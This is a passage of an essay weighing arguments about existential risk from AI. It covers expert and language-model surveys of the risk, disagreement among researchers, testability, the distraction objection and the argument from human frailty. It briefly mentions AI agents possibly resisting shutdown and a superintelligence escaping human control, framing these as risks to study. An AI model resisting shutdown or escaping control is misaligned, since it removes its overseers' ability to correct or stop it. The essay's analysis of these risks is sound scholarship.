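Surveys avoid the problem of choosing steps because respondents estimate the overall risk directly. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it reached. One question was how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

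So few people replied that the typical researcher might think something quite different. Those who worry about the risk may have been keener to answer. But even if everyone who didn't reply would have said zero, the mean would still be about 2.4 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also acknowledges that apparently unimportant changes in phrasing affect the answers, which is why the group asks similar questions in several ways.

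*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a newer survey with a more definite question. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The published summary doesn't give a response rate or the spread of these estimates. A catastrophe of that size would usually not be existential.

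Estimates of the risk can depend more on who answers than on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event about the risk a version of the 2023 question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers'. This is surely partly because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go to such an event.

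Close agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. But 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, and nobody has established why.

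### Whether a physicist should have warned us

Most of Hawking's argument about AI came from people who work in that field, and Russell makes much the same argument. People who dismiss Hawking's warning often say that he was an authority on black holes speaking outside his field. That objection would be decisive if the evidence for the warning were his fame rather than this argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as 10 to 20 per cent and Yoshua Bengio's as 20 per cent. Hawking never gave a figure, and his hedged warnings commit him to less than either estimate. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade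 at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Others with equal expertise think the fear is misplaced. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and the same list gives his estimate as below 0.01 per cent, at least a thousand times lower than theirs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Swoboda and colleagues observe that when leading experts differ this much, at least one group must be fundamentally wrong.

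Looking for bias doesn't settle who is right about the risk. People who study existential risk usually chose to because it worried them, and Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected in this way. But people who build AI for a living have a motive to think it safe. Knowing how to train a neural network also doesn't make anyone good at predicting how governments will respond to one.

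This disagreement makes it hard to deny the risk with much confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that LeCun is right and a 10 per cent chance that Hinton's lower figure is right should put the risk at about 1 per cent (0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%), a hundred times LeCun's upper limit. To share his confidence, they would need to be almost certain that Hinton and Bengio were wrong, and ideally be able to say why.

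### Whether anyone could test the claim

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, called the fear of AI unscientific in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. In his view, those who fear AI mostly reply that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

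A prediction that AI will kill everyone some day, by some means, is compatible with anything we might observe until it happens. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the end date for his estimate partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. But surviving to 2070 would be only weak evidence against the risk. Someone who had thought a 5 per cent risk and no risk equally likely would still give the 5 per cent view a probability of about 49 per cent.

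However, the claim that AI will never endanger humanity is just as hard to test, so Andreessen's objection counts equally against a confident denial. People can test parts of the argument without risking extinction, such as whether AI agents resist being shut down or whether machines speed up their own development. They can also check forecasts of smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

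The dispute also seems to be mostly about questions that evidence could bear on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026, first posted December 2025) analysed what guests said about AI on the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each argument into its premises, including unstated ones. They then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair differed, leaving out disagreements that would disappear if a more basic one were settled.

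In the 7,477 pairs where they found such a difference, on average, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and only 11 per cent about values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could contain a bad one before it did irreversible harm.

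The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of opinion, and language models classified their disagreements. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none invented, but they didn't check the classifications. The results still fit the example of LeCun and Yampolskiy. People can observe whether AI improves gradually, but it's harder to find out whether a failure could be reversed, because fixing small failures doesn't prove that people could fix a large one.

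### Whether the warning distracts from present harms

Some critics object more to the warning's effects than to its truth. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that attention to extinction may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does to society now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same complaint and mentions discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, suspects that people who have invested heavily in AI companies are using the warning to divert attention.

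Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such statements. It begins with four supposed effects of talking about existential risk.

1. It increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

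The argument then says that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

Swoboda and colleagues find these claims largely unsupported. They think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment and that executives dominate discussions because they are already rich and powerful. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics, judged by internet searches and funding for organisations in the field, held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose.

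This evidence is thin. Interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, and we can't tell from search trends whether it would have. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The co-authors also say there is no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment, but Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he shared Hawking's fears.

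Whether warnings about extinction take attention away from present harms depends largely on whether total attention is fixed. If a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI and gives half of them to extinction, present harms get 50. If alarm about extinction leads it to spend 300 hours, split the same way, present harms get 150. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which would do little about a machine that seeks power. Other measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents, would help with both problems.

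Hawking warned of both in his 2014 article and didn't treat them as rivals. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk about the risk less or differently, but it wouldn't make the risk smaller.

### Whether human weakness is the real problem

A related argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, is that AI poses an existential risk only because people are careless, greedy, gullible or malicious. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which we already have good reason to do because they also lead to biased software and reckless products. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

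They accept that many serious risks from AI come from familiar human failings and that better regulation would help, but they reject the conclusion. Separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could reply that combining the results without enough care was itself a human failing. By that standard, though, every technological accident comes from human failing, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. An investigator may blame a collapsed bridge on human error, but engineers still have to study how wind affects bridges to know which error to avoid. Similarly, finding out which human mistakes could let a superintelligence escape control requires studying how it might escape.

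Some failings may be impossible to fix. People will go on being forgetful and overconfident, and companies will go on competing. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligence does pose an existential risk, people will probably have only one chance to get it right.
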